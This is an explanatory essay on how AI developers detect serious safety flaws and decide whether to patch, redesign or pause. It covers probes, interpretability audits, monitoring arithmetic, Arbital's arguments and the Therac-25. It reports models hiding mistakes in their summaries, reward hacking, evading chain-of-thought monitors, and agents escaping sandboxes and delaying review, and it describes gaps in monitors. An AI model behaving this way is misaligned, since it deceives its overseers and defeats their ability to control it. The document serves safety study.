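# Whether a serious safety flaw should stop an AI project, force a redesign or be patched

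## What is a serious safety flaw, and what can a developer do about it?

A serious safety flaw is a fault in an AI model, its training or its safeguards that could plausibly lead to severe harm if left alone. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models, look for such flaws by testing how a model behaves, logging its actions, and reading its chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out before its answer or action. They also use interpretability, a set of methods for examining a model's internal activity to work out what it computes. A common tool is the probe, a small classifier that flags a chosen property, such as deception, in that activity. Evidence of a flaw from any of these sources is a finding. The developer must then decide whether to stop, rework the method that produced the flaw, or carry on while engineers patch it.

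How much a flaw matters depends partly on what the model can do. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives five criteria for the capabilities the company prepares for in advance: the risk should be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. The company rates a capability "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" if it could open new ones. The full text of the *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during the development of a model with Critical capabilities, whether or not the company plans to release it. Such a capability makes a flaw more dangerous, though it is not itself a flaw. For example, a weak chatbot that misreports its own errors wastes its user's time, but a model with the same tendency and Critical hacking skills could conceal something far worse from the people who supervise it.

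### How a frontier model is made

Developers build a model in stages, and each stage offers different chances to notice a problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a sequence from data collection through two phases of training to deployment and monitoring after release. It adds that outsiders know little about how companies develop the most advanced models, and least of all about systems used only internally. Open projects are better documented. For example, the K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes the development of six models at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, the largest with about 375 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

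In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. The largest K2-Horizon model processed 15.1 trillion tokens in this stage, which took most of the computing power. About every 250 training steps, the engineers saved a checkpoint, a copy of the model at that point. They made 40 rollbacks, or returns to an earlier checkpoint, and the deepest discarded 4,217 steps, about 2% of the phase in which it occurred. The rollbacks addressed unstable training, chiefly sudden jumps in the model's prediction error, not safety problems. Rolling back is routine when the fault shows up on a graph. Safety findings at this stage tend to concern the contents of the data and the model's raw abilities, because a model fresh from pre-training mostly continues text and has not yet learned a consistent way of responding to users.

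Post-training turns this base model into an assistant or an agent. It includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from demonstrations, and reinforcement learning (RL), which scores the model's attempts at a task and strengthens the behaviour that scored higher. The K2 Team trained separate RL versions of its largest model for five domains, including search and tool use. In each domain, the model acted in an environment such as a sandbox (a sealed-off computer) or a conversation with a simulated user, and an automatic verifier scored the outcome. The team then merged the versions into one model and finished by training it on another round of demonstrations.

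Developers also encounter reward hacking, getting a high training score without doing the intended task, most often during RL, so they can find safety flaws while a run is still under way. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* (2026), OpenAI monitors all its frontier RL runs in layers. Probes scan the model's internal activity, reviewer models then examine its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the full transcript to decide whether a human needs to step in.

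Next the developer combines the model with other components, such as content filters and software that lets it use tools, and deploys the resulting system. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) distinguishes internal deployment, in which employees use a model for practical work, from external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Even internal use carries risk. Employees can give a model access to the wider internet, the company's chat system and its code, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 noted in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026). At this point, staff find flaws by checking logs or noticing something odd. After release, customers and outside researchers find them too, because they try the system in far more situations than any test suite contains.

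Each training stage starts from the checkpoint that the previous stage produced, so the work needed to repair a flaw depends on when it entered. A flaw that surfaces in internal use may have entered during RL, or months earlier with the pre-training data. If it entered during post-training, the developer can return to the end of the earlier training and repeat only what came after, which took 13.3 days for the largest K2-Horizon model. A flaw that came from the pre-training data may force the developer to repeat the stage that uses the most computing power. The relative size of the stages may well differ at companies that use more of their computing power for RL.

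### Where a flaw can lie

Some flaws lie in how a model tends to behave. While OpenAI was training its GPT-5.6 series, several instances of the model wrote instructions into their own summaries to hide mistakes or misaligned behaviour from the user, as Financial Express reported in *Self-generated prompts & deception* (2026). OpenAI cautioned that individual cases do not show how common the behaviour is (CNA, *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, 2026). Frequency is also hard to establish because some bad behaviour appears only in certain contexts, a pattern known as conditional misalignment, and standard tests can miss it.

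The training process can be at fault before anyone has seen the model misbehave. For example, an automatic grader might give full marks whenever a program passes its tests, without checking whether the model edited them. Each time the model earns full marks by editing the tests, training reinforces that behaviour, and the same will happen to the next model the company trains with that grader. To address such faults, OpenAI's guidelines for RL, which The Indian Express summarised in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026), recommend cleaning the training data and tuning graders to penalise hacks. They also advise developers to hide the model's chain of thought from automated graders, so that the model does not learn to leave out incriminating reasoning.

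Safeguards, such as sandboxes, filters and monitors, limit the harm a model can do if it behaves badly. They can have gaps even when the model is well behaved. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that before the summer of 2026 its monitoring concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. Engineers can close a gap like this without retraining anything, but doing so takes more computing power. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses roughly 20% of the computing power that the monitored models use to run.

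Tests are also safeguards, in a broad sense, but a faulty test does harm indirectly, by hiding faults that could hurt people. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use. Because of this evaluation awareness, good behaviour in a test may not carry over to ordinary work. A faulty test is a reason for doubt about the model, but is not in itself evidence against it. The forum post *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* (2026), for example, criticises the tests run by Anthropic, the model's developer, for underestimating evaluation awareness and relying on evaluators that come largely from the same model family. It concludes that some of the verdicts are more confident than the methods warrant, but expressly does not conclude that the model is unsafe.

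### The range of responses

The lightest response is to continue the project while watching the model more closely. The developer adds monitoring, tests more often or revises its estimate of the risk, without changing the model or the method. Anthropic did something close to this with Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. In their September 2026 system card (the safety document that accompanies a release), it raised its rating of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" after recent incidents, and it released the models. Closer monitoring only gives the developer earlier warning, and the quality of that warning depends on how reliable the detector is. A developer may therefore want a held-out detector, which is a detection method kept out of training so that its results stay independent.

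A patch is a targeted change that suppresses a flaw without changing the method that produced it. It might be a new filter, a short round of extra training on corrected examples, or a line in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation). In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that it had largely dealt with certain issues on claude.ai by updating the system prompt, and that it was working on them in training for future releases. The underlying tendencies remained in the models, so anyone who ran them without that prompt could still encounter the same issues.

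A developer who rolls a model back loses everything it learned after the chosen checkpoint, good and bad. For a product already on the market, a rollback means putting an earlier version back into service. It removes a flaw only if the flaw entered after that checkpoint. It also doesn't change the data or the reward that produced the flaw, so resuming training unchanged is likely to produce it again. The K2 Team describes a small mechanical version of this problem. Their automatic monitor returned a run to an earlier checkpoint when the error jumped, but nothing prevented it from resuming from the same checkpoint repeatedly.

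A redesign changes the method itself: the data, the reward, the training procedure, the architecture or the structure of the system. If the change affects training, the developer must retrain from a point before the flaw arose, so a redesign often includes a rollback. Everything upstream of the change stays the same, so a company that rewrites its RL grader keeps any faults in its base model. It also trades a method with known faults for one with no track record, and a grader that closes one loophole may open another.

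Abandoning the model is the most drastic response. The company does not release it, stops using it internally and trains nothing further from its checkpoints. Holding a model back until it meets a standard, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, is a pause if the company still intends to release it. Abandonment removes the danger from that one model but leaves the company's data, graders and procedures unchanged, so a successor built with them may have the same flaw. Abandoning a model can therefore change the company's training method less than a modest redesign would.

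### Pausing and redesigning

A pause halts a stated activity, such as a training run, internal use or release, until the developer meets some condition. Pausing and redesigning are separate decisions, although people often speak of them as degrees of the same thing. A company can decide whether to continue work separately from what to change, so it can pause, redesign, do both or do neither.

A hypothetical case shows all four combinations. A company is training a model to write software, and the model tests its own code and tells the user that all the tests passed when some failed. A probe for deception flags the internal activity behind these reports, and checking the logs confirms that the reports are false. The likely cause is a grader that scored each report on how satisfied a user would be with it, without checking it against the test results.

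| | The method stays the same | The developer changes the method |
|---|---|---|
| Work continues | Training goes on. Engineers patch the product so that the raw test results appear next to the model's report. | Staff keep using the current model, with a monitor on its reports. Meanwhile a team builds a grader that checks each report against the test log, for the next training run. |
| Work pauses | The company delays release while investigators try the probe on fresh cases and test a patch. If the patch holds, release goes ahead and the old grader stays in use. | The company stops the RL run, returns to a checkpoint from before the false reports began, and restarts with the new grader. |

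If a company redesigns without pausing, the current model keeps its flaw until the rework is finished. Pausing without a redesign gives the company time, but how useful that time is depends on what its investigators learn. Pausing alone may be sensible when nobody yet knows whether the fault is in the model, the grader or the probe.

In practice, pauses are usually partial. In August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold while smaller-scale training and evaluations continued. Some of the research projects it had halted after a security incident in July resumed under new controls, while others needed further changes first.

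A pause also needs a trigger and a condition for resuming. Companies usually commit to halt development if dangerous capabilities emerge before suitable mitigations are ready, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. That commitment would not stop the software model in the invented case, which has a bad disposition but no new dangerous capability. The condition for resuming may be a completed fix or something as demanding as a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety cases come from older safety-critical industries, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. OpenAI describes them as a standard it is still building towards, according to The Indian Express.

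One view is that a flaw like the false test reports is a local fault, which engineers can correct while they keep using the method. The other is that the flaw is a sign that the method is unsound, and that the next model made with it will have the same flaw or one that nobody has found yet.

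## When is a finding from inside a model strong enough to act on?

A developer needs to establish that a flaw is real before judging whether it is reason to abandon the method behind it. Some findings from a model's internals show only that a pattern of internal activity tends to accompany a behaviour. Others provide stronger evidence by showing that changing the pattern changes the behaviour. A correlation may justify a closer look or a short pause, but a redesign requires causal evidence because engineers need to know what to change.

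### Probes

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token. These numbers are the model's activations. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, describe the baseline way to build a probe from them. Researchers start with labelled examples, such as honest and dishonest statements, and record the activations at one layer while the model reads them. They then fit a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to tell the two groups apart:

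p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Here h is the list of activations, w holds a weight for each number in the list, b is a constant, and p is the estimated probability that the property is present. The developer sets a threshold for p, above which the probe flags the property as present. A lower threshold catches more real cases but produces more false alarms.

Probes take little compute to run, since the model computes its activations anyway. Their main weakness is that they depend on the labelled examples used to train them. The hypothetical coding model, for example, told users that all its tests had passed when some had failed. If most of the dishonest examples in its deception probe's training data mentioned failing tests, the probe may have learned to detect that subject, and it will then flag honest reports of failure too. Engineers can check for this by testing the probe on pairs of transcripts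 that differ only in honesty.

*Rogue AI agents is surface level monitoring enough*, a forum post on probes for AI agents, raises the concern that a probe may partly recover evidence already in the text. In that case, it would add little to reading the transcript. The post also stresses that probes need to work across tasks and models, including ones unlike those in their training examples.

Even a probe that passes these checks shows only that the activations carry information about deception. A model summarising a novel about a swindler has to represent lying to follow the plot, and a probe may respond to that even though the summary is honest.

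### Learned features

A probe can find only a property that somebody thought to label. A sparse autoencoder avoids this restriction. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of components, using only a few at a time. Researchers call these components features, and each corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activations. They name a feature by looking at the text that activates it most strongly. The name is an interpretation, and it may fit those examples better than it fits other text that activates the feature.

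*AI safety at the frontier paper highlights July 25*, a review of recent research, reports that persona vectors can reliably detect when a model expresses a character trait. These vectors are directions that researchers derive from a plain-language description of the trait. The review also covers attribution graphs, which map how features influence one another as a model produces an answer. The graphs replicated across several models but could explain only a minority of prompts, so a developer who finds a suspicious feature can't count on tracing it to a cause.

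Anthropic's newer method, the natural language autoencoder, describes activations in sentences. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, one module turns an activation into a text description and another turns the description back into an activation. RL trains the two together to make the rebuilt activation match the original. This rewards descriptions that preserve information, which isn't quite the same as rewarding true ones, so it is easy to overrate a fluent sentence about what a model is "thinking."

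### Causal tests

Researchers test whether an internal signal contributes to a behaviour by changing the signal and checking whether the behaviour changes. In the simplest version, called steering, they add a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations while the model runs, using a positive multiple to amplify the signal or a negative one to suppress it.

OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports a test of whether features found inside a model affect its misbehaviour. Earlier work had shown that training a model on bad answers in one narrow area, such as insecure code, could make it misbehave in unrelated areas. OpenAI reproduced the effect by training GPT-4o to give incorrect advice on car maintenance. When a user then asked for quick ways to make money, the model suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.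 Using sparse autoencoders, the researchers found a set of features, which they called "misaligned persona" features, that became more active in models with this problem. Steering a model towards one of these features amplified the misbehaviour, and steering away from it suppressed it. Further training on correct information also moved a model back towards helpful behaviour.

Amplifying or suppressing a direction inside a model gives much better evidence than a probe's correlation, but it still has limits. If amplifying a direction produces bad behaviour, the direction can cause that behaviour, but it may not have done so when the model misbehaved on its own. Suppression is more informative, provided that the rest of the model's behaviour stays intact. A strong enough push in almost any direction can damage a model, which may then stop lying only because its output is incoherent. To check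 for this, researchers can compare the result with the effect of an equally strong push in a random direction, and test whether the model still performs ordinary tasks.

For the hypothetical coding model, engineers would suppress the suspected direction and rerun the same programming tasks. If the model began to report its failed tests accurately, they would have good evidence that the direction contributed to the false reports. If it just stopped writing reports, they would have learned very little. Neither result would show where the direction came from. To conclude that the grader caused it, they would need to train a copy of the model with a different grader and compare the two models.

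### Audits with and without a planted flaw

A causal test requires a suspected flaw to test for, and developers often start without one. In March 2025, Marks and colleagues addressed this problem in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* by planting an objective in a language model and asking four teams to find it. This "auditing game" is limited as evidence about interpretability. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, its sparse autoencoders were used largely to search the training data for passages that pointed to the objective. That works only when the training data contain such passages, and a flaw that comes from a badly designed reward may leave none.

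The same review reports that a more recent audit with natural language autoencoders succeeded without access to the training data, but that interpreting even a single activation this way takes considerable resources. It recommends using the method to generate hypotheses that auditors then validate independently, which seems about right given how the autoencoders are trained.

*AuditBench* (2026) offers a broader comparison, using 56 models with planted behaviours, some subtle and some overt, that were also trained not to confess. It measures how often an AI investigator succeeds with different sets of tools. Some tools that did well in isolation failed to improve the investigator's results. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with black-box tools, which need only the model's inputs and outputs. The most effective of these used other models to generate varied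 prompts for the one under investigation. Models that had learned the behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than those that had learned it from demonstrations.

On this evidence, a developer that relied only on a model's internals would give up its best tools. A search that finds no flaw also deserves caution, because a planted flaw may be easier to find than an unintentional one, and in practice nobody knows beforehand that there is a flaw to find.

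Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to audit Claude Opus 4.6, a model without a planted flaw, before release. In one scenario, the model learned that an engineer who was having an affair planned to shut it down. It declined to blackmail him, gave an ethical reason, and never mentioned a test in its written reasoning. But its decoded activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". The Decoder reports that unspoken recognition of a test exceeded 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, while stated recognition stayed near zero in most of them.

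Anthropic still released Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The finding weakened the evidence for the model's good behaviour without showing that it behaved badly. Researchers need an intervention to show that recognising a test changes what a model does, and OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had already tried one on other models. Covert misbehaviour became more frequent when they removed signs of test awareness from a model's written reasoning, and rarer when they added such signs.

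The effect may not always run in that direction. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models that often reason about what an evaluation is looking for. To OpenAI's surprise, these models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained somewhat useful for comparing models. When a developer learns that a model recognises its tests, the sensible response is to make the tests more realistic and check the results against ordinary use. Stopping the project on that finding alone would be hard to justify.

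### Why most flags may be wrong

Monitoring is also difficult because serious misbehaviour is usually rare. Suppose 1 transcript in 1,000 is bad, and a probe catches 95% of the bad transcripts but wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. In a million transcripts, it would catch 950 of the 1,000 bad ones and wrongly flag 9,990 good ones, so only about 9% of the flagged transcripts would be bad.

| | Bad transcripts | Good transcripts | Share that is bad |
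|---|---|---|---|
| All transcripts | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| The probe raises a flag | 950 | 9,990 | about 9% |
| A second, independent check agrees | 855 | about 100 | about 90% |

The probe's flag is right only about 9% of the time, because 1% of the good transcripts is about ten times the number of bad ones. The second check in the table catches 90% of the bad transcripts that reach it and has the same 1% false alarm rate. The odds that a transcript is bad start at 1 to 999. The probe's flag multiplies them by 95 (95% divided by 1%), and a flag from the second check multiplies them by 90, which brings them to about 8.6 to 1.

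Requiring both checks to agree also means missing more bad transcripts, 145 of the 1,000 compared with 50 for the probe alone. How often a flag is right depends on the share of transcripts that are bad, which the developer seldom knows. If only 1 in 10,000 is bad, a flag that both checks support is right less than half the time.

The final share depends heavily on whether the second check is independent of the probe. If the second check confirmed half of the probe's false alarms instead of 1%, the share would fall from about 90% to about 15%. This could happen if both checks responded to the same alarming vocabulary. A reviewer that reads the transcript is less independent than it seems if the probe mostly picks up evidence from the same text.

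A second check that relies on the model's chain of thought can also fail because the model may not write down what matters. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's warning about GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning gives monitors less information than that of earlier models. If the trend continues, OpenAI expects to lose much of its confidence that its current monitoring can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. The trend continued in part with the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra. Its system card, which thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes, describes the model as better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

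In the example above, suppose the second check caught only 50% of the bad transcripts that reached it. About 83% of the transcripts flagged by both checks would still be bad, so the staff who handle alerts might notice nothing wrong. But the system would now miss more than half of the bad transcripts, and a developer that judges its monitoring by the share of alerts that turn out to be real would not see this.

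The overall rate of flags can be informative even when individual flags are unreliable. A probe with a 1% false-alarm rate should raise about 100 flags in 10,000 good transcripts. If the count jumps to 300 midway through a training run, something has changed, though the change may only be a new kind of task. OpenAI tracks the number of flags across training steps and uses the results to help decide whether to continue, modify or pause a run.

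### OpenAI's layered monitoring

OpenAI addresses the same arithmetic problem by checking each transcript lightly at first and examining the few that look suspicious more closely. In August 2026, OpenAI described running its probes on every token a model produced. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) sets out four automated layers followed by a human response.

The probes form layer 0. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI tunes them to catch as much as possible, even though this causes false alarms. The reviewer model at layer 1 looks at the agent's recent activity, while the investigative agent at layer 2 can go back through its full history and run code in isolation to check the evidence. Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* (2026) explains that sensitive work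 also has a layer 3, which compares the transcript with network logs and other records before alerting a person. This comparison may be the most valuable, since network logs don't depend on what the model wrote.

OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the traffic that the probes did not flag, because it is still assessing whether they detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. In the million-transcript example, this sample would contain about 49,000 transcripts, more than four times as many as the probe flagged, but only two or three of the 50 bad ones that the probe missed. The sample therefore adds little protection, but it gives the company some idea of what the probes are missing.

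OpenAI skips the probes for frontier RL runs and internal use of Codex, its coding agent, and sends everything to the reviewer. NDTV Profit attributes this to the probes' sensitivity. Reviewing everything adds overhead, and OpenAI noted in August that the overhead of its monitoring, which it estimated at 20%, varied widely between workloads.

The August post also includes a rule for doubtful cases. When the system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In October OpenAI was still working on a safeguard that would pause the activity automatically if nobody had dismissed the alert in that time.

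The evidence that the system works is encouraging but comes mostly from OpenAI. When the company replayed its July security incident with the new monitors running, the monitors alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment. That was more than 30 hours before the agents breached another company's systems in the original incident. In September the monitors caught a new breach during training within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its frontier models while it strengthened containment.

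METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control untrustworthy models, tested an earlier version of OpenAI's monitoring system over three weeks in July and August. Diario TI reports that up to about 10% of the Codex traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July, and that the testers found ways for an agent to delay or avoid review. OpenAI says it has since fixed most of the weaknesses. It has not published detection rates, so outsiders cannot work out how often the system's alerts are right or how much it misses.

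Anthropic and Google DeepMind also use probes first and pass suspicious cases to a language model, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026). But their systems look for users who misuse a model, so their results provide little evidence about a model that misbehaves on its own.

### The burden of proof

Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, work continues only if someone can show that the alarm is false. The case for placing the burden of proof on continuing is strongest when harm would be severe and fast. Investigating may take days, and if work continues in the meantime, the harm may be complete before the investigation ends. The developer also has the logs, the model and the staff who understand them, so it is better placed than anyone else to settle the doubt.

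Pausing is worthwhile when p × L is greater than C, where p is the probability that the flag is right, L is the loss a pause would prevent, and C is the cost of pausing. If p is 9%, L has to be more than about 11 times C. An hour's halt to one training run easily meets that condition if the alternative is a break-in at another company. The same flag would be a poor basis for halting all training for months.

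False alarms make the case harder because their harms add up. If the developer in the example paused for every flag from the probe, it would pause for more than ten good transcripts for every bad one. Staff who have seen ten false alarms in a row are likely to check the next flag less carefully. They would also be under pressure to call a flag false before the half hour ran out. The company would have a reason to make its detectors less sensitive or, worse, to train the model until the flags stopped.

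OpenAI already has a mild form of this problem. Diario TI reports that false alarms keep the company from running alerts around the clock for all its work. Alerts from frontier training can page someone at any hour, but those from other traffic do so only during working hours, and the company has switched paging off for internal Codex use.

These drawbacks support applying the rule only after several checks have agreed, and keeping the first pause narrow. They are a weaker argument for letting work continue by default, since a false alarm about one run wastes hours, while a missed break-in may be impossible to undo. A flag from the deception probe would justify holding back the hypothetical coding model's reports while someone compared them with the test logs. If the logs showed that the reports were false, the company would have grounds to halt the RL run, even if no one yet understood the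 activity inside the model. It would need the causal tests to decide what to rebuild.

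## Does a serious flaw show that the whole design is wrong?

Engineers who have traced a flaw to its cause still have to decide how much of the rest of the design to doubt. If the false test reports in the hypothetical coding model came from a careless grader, the developer might replace the grader and keep everything else. The case for changing more than that comes largely from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and from Arbital, a website for which he wrote many of the AI articles. Yudkowsky was mostly concerned with AI that could outthink its makers, so it is unclear how far his arguments apply to today's models.

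### The case for redesign

Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* proposes that the design of an advanced AI should never bring the system into conflict with its human operators. If developers find the system searching for ways to outwit them, "the design and methodology has already failed", even if the search finds nothing. One reason is that everything a program does follows from its developers' choices, so they are responsible for it and should not run a computation that looks for ways to hurt them. The other is that developers who rely on the search failing must anticipate every route it might find, and they can never be sure they have.

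The principle still allows containment. Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* separates three approaches to safety. Developers can direct an AI towards good outcomes, limit it to areas where they trust its aims, or oppose it by blocking harmful actions it would otherwise take. Opposition, such as cutting a computer off from the internet, should be only a fallback. Arbital compares it to the concrete shell around a nuclear reactor, which engineers build in case the core melts down, even though their plan does not rely on it.

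By this standard, a model's attempt to leave its sandbox reveals a serious flaw even if the attempt fails. OpenAI repaired the fallback when it strengthened containment after its September breach. A supporter of the principle would also want to know why training had produced a model that behaved this way before training resumed.

The principle is more useful for judging a design than for producing one. Arbital describes implementing it as "a major open problem" and illustrates the difficulty with a shutdown button. An AI whose goal is to fetch coffee can't fetch it if switched off, so it has a reason to stop people from using the button. If its designers reward it for obeying their wish to press the button, it gains a reason to influence what they wish. If they reward it for shutting down on command, it gains a reason to set up a second program that will fetch the coffee anyway. A developer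 might therefore accept that a design has failed but have no sound replacement.

Security engineers worry about faults that look harmless, because an attacker may combine several of them. Yudkowsky's *AI safety mindset* adds that in AI, a strange failure can show that the algorithm is wrong, and a more capable system may expose the error in ways nobody foresaw. He cites the developers of the OpenBSD operating system, who treat every crash as a security flaw. He also cites NASA, which would not accept space probe software that would crash when seven planets lined up, however unlikely the alignment. He argues that engineers should fix every exotic failure "because it always means the underlying design is broken". He concedes that the makers of a word processor could reasonably wait for complaints, since the strict standard is meant for systems whose first failure could be catastrophic.

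These examples are good reasons to treat a strange failure as urgent, but they don't show that the remedy is to start again. OpenBSD's developers can correct the code that crashed and search the rest for the same mistake. Engineers who find a strange failure in a language model can't read its parameters the way developers read code, so it's hard for them to show either that the fault is local or that it isn't.

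Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* deals more directly with patches. It describes an AI that chooses whichever action scores highest against its goal. If the designers penalise that action, the AI switches to the next-best one, which will probably be similar. Arbital's example is an AI whose goal is to make people happy. The scores below are invented, but the penalty of 100 is Arbital's.

| Action | Original score | Score after the designers penalise giving heroin |
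|---|---|---|
| Give people heroin | 95 | −5 |
| Give people cocaine | 90 | 90 |
| Tell people jokes | 10 | 10 |

In Arbital's story, the designers go on to ban cocaine, then newly invented drugs, then machines that administer drugs, then paying humans to administer them. Each ban seems to work until the AI becomes capable enough to find another option. Eventually the designers can no longer edit its goal, and it discovers that it could alter people's brains directly.

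The designers patch the AI's goal, U₁, by adding a term, P₁, that is negative for the banned actions and zero for all others. The new goal, U₂ = U₁ + P₁, still contains whatever made the banned actions attractive. Arbital concludes that developers should list the strategies an AI may use, because a list of forbidden ones will never be complete.

The argument applies only if the AI is searching for actions that serve a goal, the world contains more near-equivalents to whatever is banned than anyone can list, and the designers can't state exactly what they value. In noughts and crosses, a ban on the centre square would work, because anyone can check that no other square does the same job.

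A comment on the forum post *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* gives a real example. Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, designed fleets for a naval wargame. It exploited a rule that let damaged warships trade places with ships in the rear, so the organisers changed the rule. Lenat wrote that the changes introduced more loopholes than they eliminated. One of the new loopholes was that a damaged ship could sink itself to keep the rest of the fleet agile.

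The post itself raises the possibility that an AI could learn the purpose behind its patches. A cleaning robot told separately not to break white, blue and red vases might infer that it shouldn't break any vases. This possibility matters more for language models than for Eurisko, because they learn by generalising from examples. If engineers penalised the hypothetical coding model for falsely reporting that all tests had passed, it might become honest. It might also learn to run fewer tests, which would score just as well with users under the old grader. Engineers would have to run experiments to find out which lesson a model learns.

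The argument from "deep deceptiveness" extends this worry to a model's reasoning. Suppose training has taught a model to drop any thought about deceiving its operators. The model sends instructions to a laboratory and notices that long ones cause delays. The delays occur because people review the instructions, but the model can't reason about that. It therefore treats the delays as a scheduling problem, turns this into an abstract puzzle, and finds a timetable that avoids the delays. It has evaded human review without any thought that its training would suppress. Legitimate work also requires every technique it used, so developers can't train them away without making the model less capable.

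On this account, the problem arises because evading review helps the model complete its task. Developers would need either to change the task so that evasion no longer helps, which is a redesign, or to understand the model well enough to notice when harmless techniques combine into something harmful. The laboratory story is deliberately fanciful, and one early reader asked why the model wouldn't do something far more mundane. The story explains how suppression could fail, but it can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

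### Precedents in engineering

Computer security had a similar dispute half a century ago. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports the findings of a panel that advised the US Air Force. People with different security clearances needed to share a computer, and any of them might be malicious. "Tiger teams" of experts had tried to break into such systems, and every known attempt had succeeded.

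Anderson's panel doubted that fixing the flaws these teams found would make a system secure. Even after the corrections there was "no assurance that all flaws have been found", and if a team failed to break in, the system's security would still be unknown. The original designers had expected users to make mistakes but not to attack the system. Because they had not followed a unified set of security principles, there was "no way to make local patches" that would compensate for this.

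The panel wanted new systems built around a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program. The mechanism had to be tamper-proof, always in use, and small enough for engineers to test completely. One commercial system fell well short because it had a supervisor program of 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, most of which operated with the memory checks suspended.

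*A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws* (1994) describes the older approach, "penetrate and patch", as an unending task in most cases. But better-designed systems still had flaws. Anderson considered Multics, an operating system with stronger access controls, one of the best available starting points. In *Thirty Years Later* (2002), Karger and Schell recall an assessment from the same era that found significant vulnerabilities in Multics, although it was more secure than its contemporaries. High assurance also requires expensive evaluations, and Cryptosmith's *The “Bug-Free Software” fallacy* reports that only a tiny fraction of security vendors pay for them.

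The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, is a starker example of the danger of a narrow fix. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) document six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, which caused deaths and serious injuries. A rotating turntable placed equipment in the beam's path. If the turntable was in the wrong position, the patient could receive a dangerously concentrated dose.

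On 26 July 1985, a Therac-25 radiation therapy machine overdosed a patient in Hamilton, Ontario. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, couldn't reproduce the malfunction but suspected a switch that indicated the turntable's position. In September it changed the system so that a single switch failure could no longer give the computer the wrong position, and added a software check. It claimed that the change was an improvement "by at least five orders of magnitude", or a factor of 100,000. Yet the company admitted in its final report to the US Food and Drug Administration that it "cannot be firm on the exact cause of the accident".

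In December 1985, a machine with the September modification overdosed a patient in Yakima, Washington. Two patients in Tyler, Texas, received overdoses in March and April 1986, and another patient in Yakima received one in January 1987. Four of the six known overdoses came after the modification. After the second Tyler accident, investigators found a software fault. Leveson and Turner believe software probably caused the Hamilton overdose as well.

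AECL's figure of 100,000 was precise but left out software. *The Therac-25 Incidents* observes that such calculations usually assume that failures are independent and omit factors that are hard to quantify. AECL had also left software out of a 1983 safety analysis, which put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion without justifying the number.

Other people had proposed broader changes before the Yakima accident. A consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended an independent check on the turntable's position in September 1985, and Canadian regulators requested one in November, but AECL didn't install it at the time. The regulators also wanted certain dose faults to force a full reset. AECL instead let operators press a key to continue up to three times, down from five.

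Leveson and Turner describe the changes AECL announced in February 1987, including a hardware circuit that stops the beam after one pulse at an unsafe level. This circuit would protect patients from a wide range of hardware and software faults, including undiagnosed ones, whereas the 1985 fix was useful only against the kind of switch failure AECL suspected.

The Therac-25 was itself a redesign, so this history supports redesign less than it seems to. Its predecessor, the Therac-20, had related software problems but injured nobody, because it had hardware interlocks that prevented an overdose. AECL left some of those protections out of the new machine and relied on software. Famous precedents are also a biased sample, because a patch that works rarely leads to an investigation. We therefore can't judge from the Therac-25 and the tiger teams how often patching fails.

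### The case for finding and fixing faults

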